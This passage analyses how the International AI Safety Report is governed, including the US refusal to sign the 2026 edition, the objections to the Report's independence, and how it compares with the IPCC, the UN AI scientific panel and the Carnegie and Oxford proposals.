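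The most obvious guess is that the US was leaving international bodies in general. Four weeks before publication, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It covered 66 organisations, according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, and one of them was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Nine days after publication, the US voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The US representative called that panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN summary of the meeting.

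The timing doesn't fit perfectly, though. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration opposed international bodies creating AI governance frameworks. Planning for the 2026 edition ended that month, so the Americans probably commented on drafts after the Action Plan came out. Either something changed in the following months, or the people who commented didn't make the decision. The Report is also a less natural target because it isn't a UN body and doesn't set standards.

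The US position had softened little by the following summer. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). That position would allow for a scientific review that recommends no policies, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that the US had returned to the Panel.

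Despite the refusal, American researchers still wrote for the 2026 edition and American AI companies still reviewed it, so the Report mainly lost the American government's name rather than American expertise.

### "Signed", "overseen" and "backed"

People sometimes describe governments as signing, overseeing or backing the Report. None of these words fits the published rules well.

"Signed" is the least accurate description. None of the 33 numbered paragraphs in the UK government's rules provides for a signature or for a government to approve the text, so it is unclear what the US declined to sign. It may have refused to let the edition list it and its nominee alongside the others, but that is a guess, and "sign" may have been the reporter's word rather than Bengio's.

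"Overseen" describes Bengio's job, not the governments'.

It is partly right to say that governments "backed" the Report. The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a report before it was written, and the 2026 edition's disclaimer refers to governments that "supported its development", not its conclusions. A government can therefore back the project while rejecting many of the findings.

A few governments have contributed forewords as well as nominating panel members. Ministers from the UK and France introduced the first full edition, and ministers from the UK and India introduced the second. France and India were each hosting the summit where that edition was due to be discussed. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition, the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that fair access to computing power and data was "essential". The Report's writers could not have recommended such access,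 because the rules forbid recommendations. The forewords show what three governments thought of the Report, but not what the other nominating governments thought.

The closest thing to an obligation is a line in the UK government's notice of July 2025 about members promoting the findings in their home countries. It applies to the members, not to the governments that nominated them, though the difference is small in practice when the member is a serving official, as about half are.

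Australia's industry department, for example, has a web page that summarises the 2026 findings and attributes the text to independent experts. The page commits Australia to nothing, and the rules did not require the department to publish it. The rules do not oblige a government to respond to the Report or change a policy because of it. They also contain no procedure for leaving, so a government that no longer wants to take part can stop.

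### The case for a panel that only advises

Speed is one reason to let governments comment on the Report but not vote on it. The UK published the first full edition eight weeks after the writers finished it. The IPCC typically takes five to seven years to produce a report, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). That paper came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. On the IPCC's schedule, a review begun at Bletchley Park would be published between late 2028 and late 2030, when few of the AI systems it described would still be in use.

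But this is an argument against government approval rather than for government nominees. The UN's scientific panel has no such nominees commenting on its drafts and released a preliminary report less than five months after its members were appointed.

The stronger reason is that no nominating government can stop the writers from publishing what they find. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, declined to put its name to the 2026 edition, but the edition still came out before the Delhi summit. If publication had needed unanimous consent, Bengio would have had to negotiate with the US government or publish nothing.

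Negotiation can also distort the science. Pouget and colleagues note that critics accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. They see the greatest danger where the evidence is thinnest, such as in estimating how likely a future scenario is. The Report's 2026 edition has a section on AI capabilities by 2030, which considers that progress might slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. If thirty governments had to agree on that section line by line, at least one would very likely ask for a more politically comfortable range.

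### Four objections

**British control.** Pouget and colleagues complained that the UK had set the procedures "unilaterally". The UK government (2025) describes the same rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be accurate. The UK published the rules on the day it announced the Panel, so the members probably had little part in writing them, but they may have accepted them afterwards.

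The British government still has a large role. Nine of the 14 Secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition worked for the government's AI Security Institute, and the Crown owns the edition's copyright. The rules had provided for Crown copyright only in the first two publications.

The best argument for the Report's independence from the UK government is that Bengio chooses the writers and, by his account, the UK agreed they should have "complete independence". Nothing on the public record suggests that British officials changed a finding. Mila also supplied five of the 14 staff in 2026, up from two of ten a year earlier. Pouget and colleagues called the British institute's expertise "a significant boon" to the Report.

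This is a good answer to the charge of interference, but the Report still depends on the British government. It was produced without the US government, but producing it without the British one would be much harder, at least until another host took over.

**Officials on the Panel.** The 2026 edition's executive summary credits "over 100 independent experts, including nominees" from governments and international organisations. A serving official whose own government nominated them is not independent in the ordinary sense. The summary on Bengio's website is even looser, mentioning over 100 contributors and then stating that "these independent experts collectively had full discretion" over the content. Read literally, that gives Panel members a power the rules reserve for Bengio.

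The defence of the Report's independence is that the officials have no vote, so their loyalties matter less, and Bengio can ignore an official who only wants a paragraph to sound nicer. This is mostly convincing, although outsiders have to trust that he ignores such requests.

One criticism of the Panel is that it includes too few countries. Pouget and colleagues described the participants as a few dozen countries, "largely high-income". The small number can be defended on the grounds that the Report has a narrow subject and most needs the few countries that build the most advanced systems, but this argument is weaker now that the United States is no longer on the Panel. Pouget and colleagues also wanted any future host of such a report to attract, "as an absolute minimum", the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI. The Panel still includes China, but without the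 United States it no longer meets that minimum.

Governments don't have to agree to the Report's findings, so they can easily ignore them. Pouget and colleagues argue that negotiating a scientific summary is valuable in itself, because the officials who do it also take part in other international talks and in policymaking at home. They credit the high level of political support for the IPCC with getting its findings directly into national and international policies.

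Supporters of the Report have a weaker reply to this objection than to the other three. They can say that approval doesn't guarantee commitment, since the United States has now decided to leave the IPCC too. But a government that leaves the IPCC can't undo its approval of earlier summaries, and other countries can keep quoting them back to it. Countries can't use the Report this way, because no government approved any of its text.

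### Two other ways to do it

The UK cited the IPCC as an inspiration for the Report's rules, but left out the IPCC's best-known feature.

| Body | Who takes part | Governments' say over the text | Time per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report's Panel | One nominee for each of 29 countries and three organisations | Nominees comment on drafts | About a year |
| IPCC | Appointed scientists and 195 member states | States approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Typically five to seven years |
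| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 people serving in a personal capacity | None | One year |

Even in the IPCC, line-by-line approval applies to the summary for policymakers and not to the much longer scientific report behind it.

A UN committee that studies the effects of atomic radiation is closer to the Report's design. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids the economic side of its subject. The committee also draws authority from UN General Assembly resolutions acknowledging its work, which the Report lacks.

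Governments have a say in who sits on the UN's AI panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required an open call for candidates and allowed at most two members of any nationality. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General picked 40, and the General Assembly appointed them as a group by 117 votes to 2. The UN has no power to review or approve what the panel writes.

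This produced a wider spread of countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts of eight African nationalities, whereas the Report's Panel includes only three African countries. It also lists two Americans, who kept their places even though the US government voted against the appointments, because they don't represent it. The American seat on the Report's Panel disappeared when the government lost interest.

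The UN also has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and members must keep doing so. The open call lets more people in but doesn't guarantee their independence, and disputes have continued. Ukraine said it abstained in the vote because the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed.

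In the February debate, the British representative urged the UN panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The Report had published its own two years earlier, which gave it one advantage when the panel started.

Like Bengio, Amandeep Gill works on both projects. He is the UN's nominee on the Report's Panel and coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. He could not be a member of the UN panel, because the resolution excludes UN employees.

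### What Carnegie and Oxford proposed

Before the UN settled on this design, two groups of researchers suggested giving governments more power over at least one report.

Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports because they thought no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with member states closely involved, much as they are in the IPCC. Independent academics would write a narrower one, at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI. It would resemble the existing International AI Safety Report but have a permanent home and more countries taking part.

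They considered three hosts for it:

- **The network of national AI safety institutes** had the right kind of staff, but covered few countries.
- **The OECD** had the strongest record of producing regular technical reports, but has a reputation as a club of rich nations and would struggle to include China as an equal.
- **The International Science Council**, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, scored well on independence and global reach but had less secure funding.

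The paper suggested that the UK might need to carry on until one of them was ready. Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the paper, was also writing for the Report, and Scott Singer, another co-author, joined the Report's writers for the 2026 edition.

The Oxford proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would involve both scientists and governments in a single UN process. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft an annual report and submit it to a council of 40 elected member states. Anyone currently working for a government or a company would be barred from the committee, which would have ruled out more than half of the Report's Panel.

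The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, which would take 27 votes if all 40 states voted. Any state could add a dissenting footnote. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could in principle block it.

Under those rules, a government in the American position in 2026 could not have stopped the report or changed a word of it alone. It could have stated its objection in a footnote for readers to see. Under the Report's own dispute rule, the American nominee probably had a similar option. The Oxford plan's weakness is that 27 governments could rewrite a finding they disliked, however good the evidence. Morse and colleagues accepted some political influence to get governments to take the report seriously.

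The General Assembly adopted neither plan. It created a panel of scientists and gave states no power over the text, so there are now two scientist-led reports that no government has to approve. Pouget and colleagues had warned against roughly this kind of UN report, because they feared it would dilute the material on risk without gaining the political weight that comes from involving governments.

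Governments do at least discuss the UN report. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they had the panel's findings available. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in its 2027 session, so states that want a vote on the wording could still ask for one.
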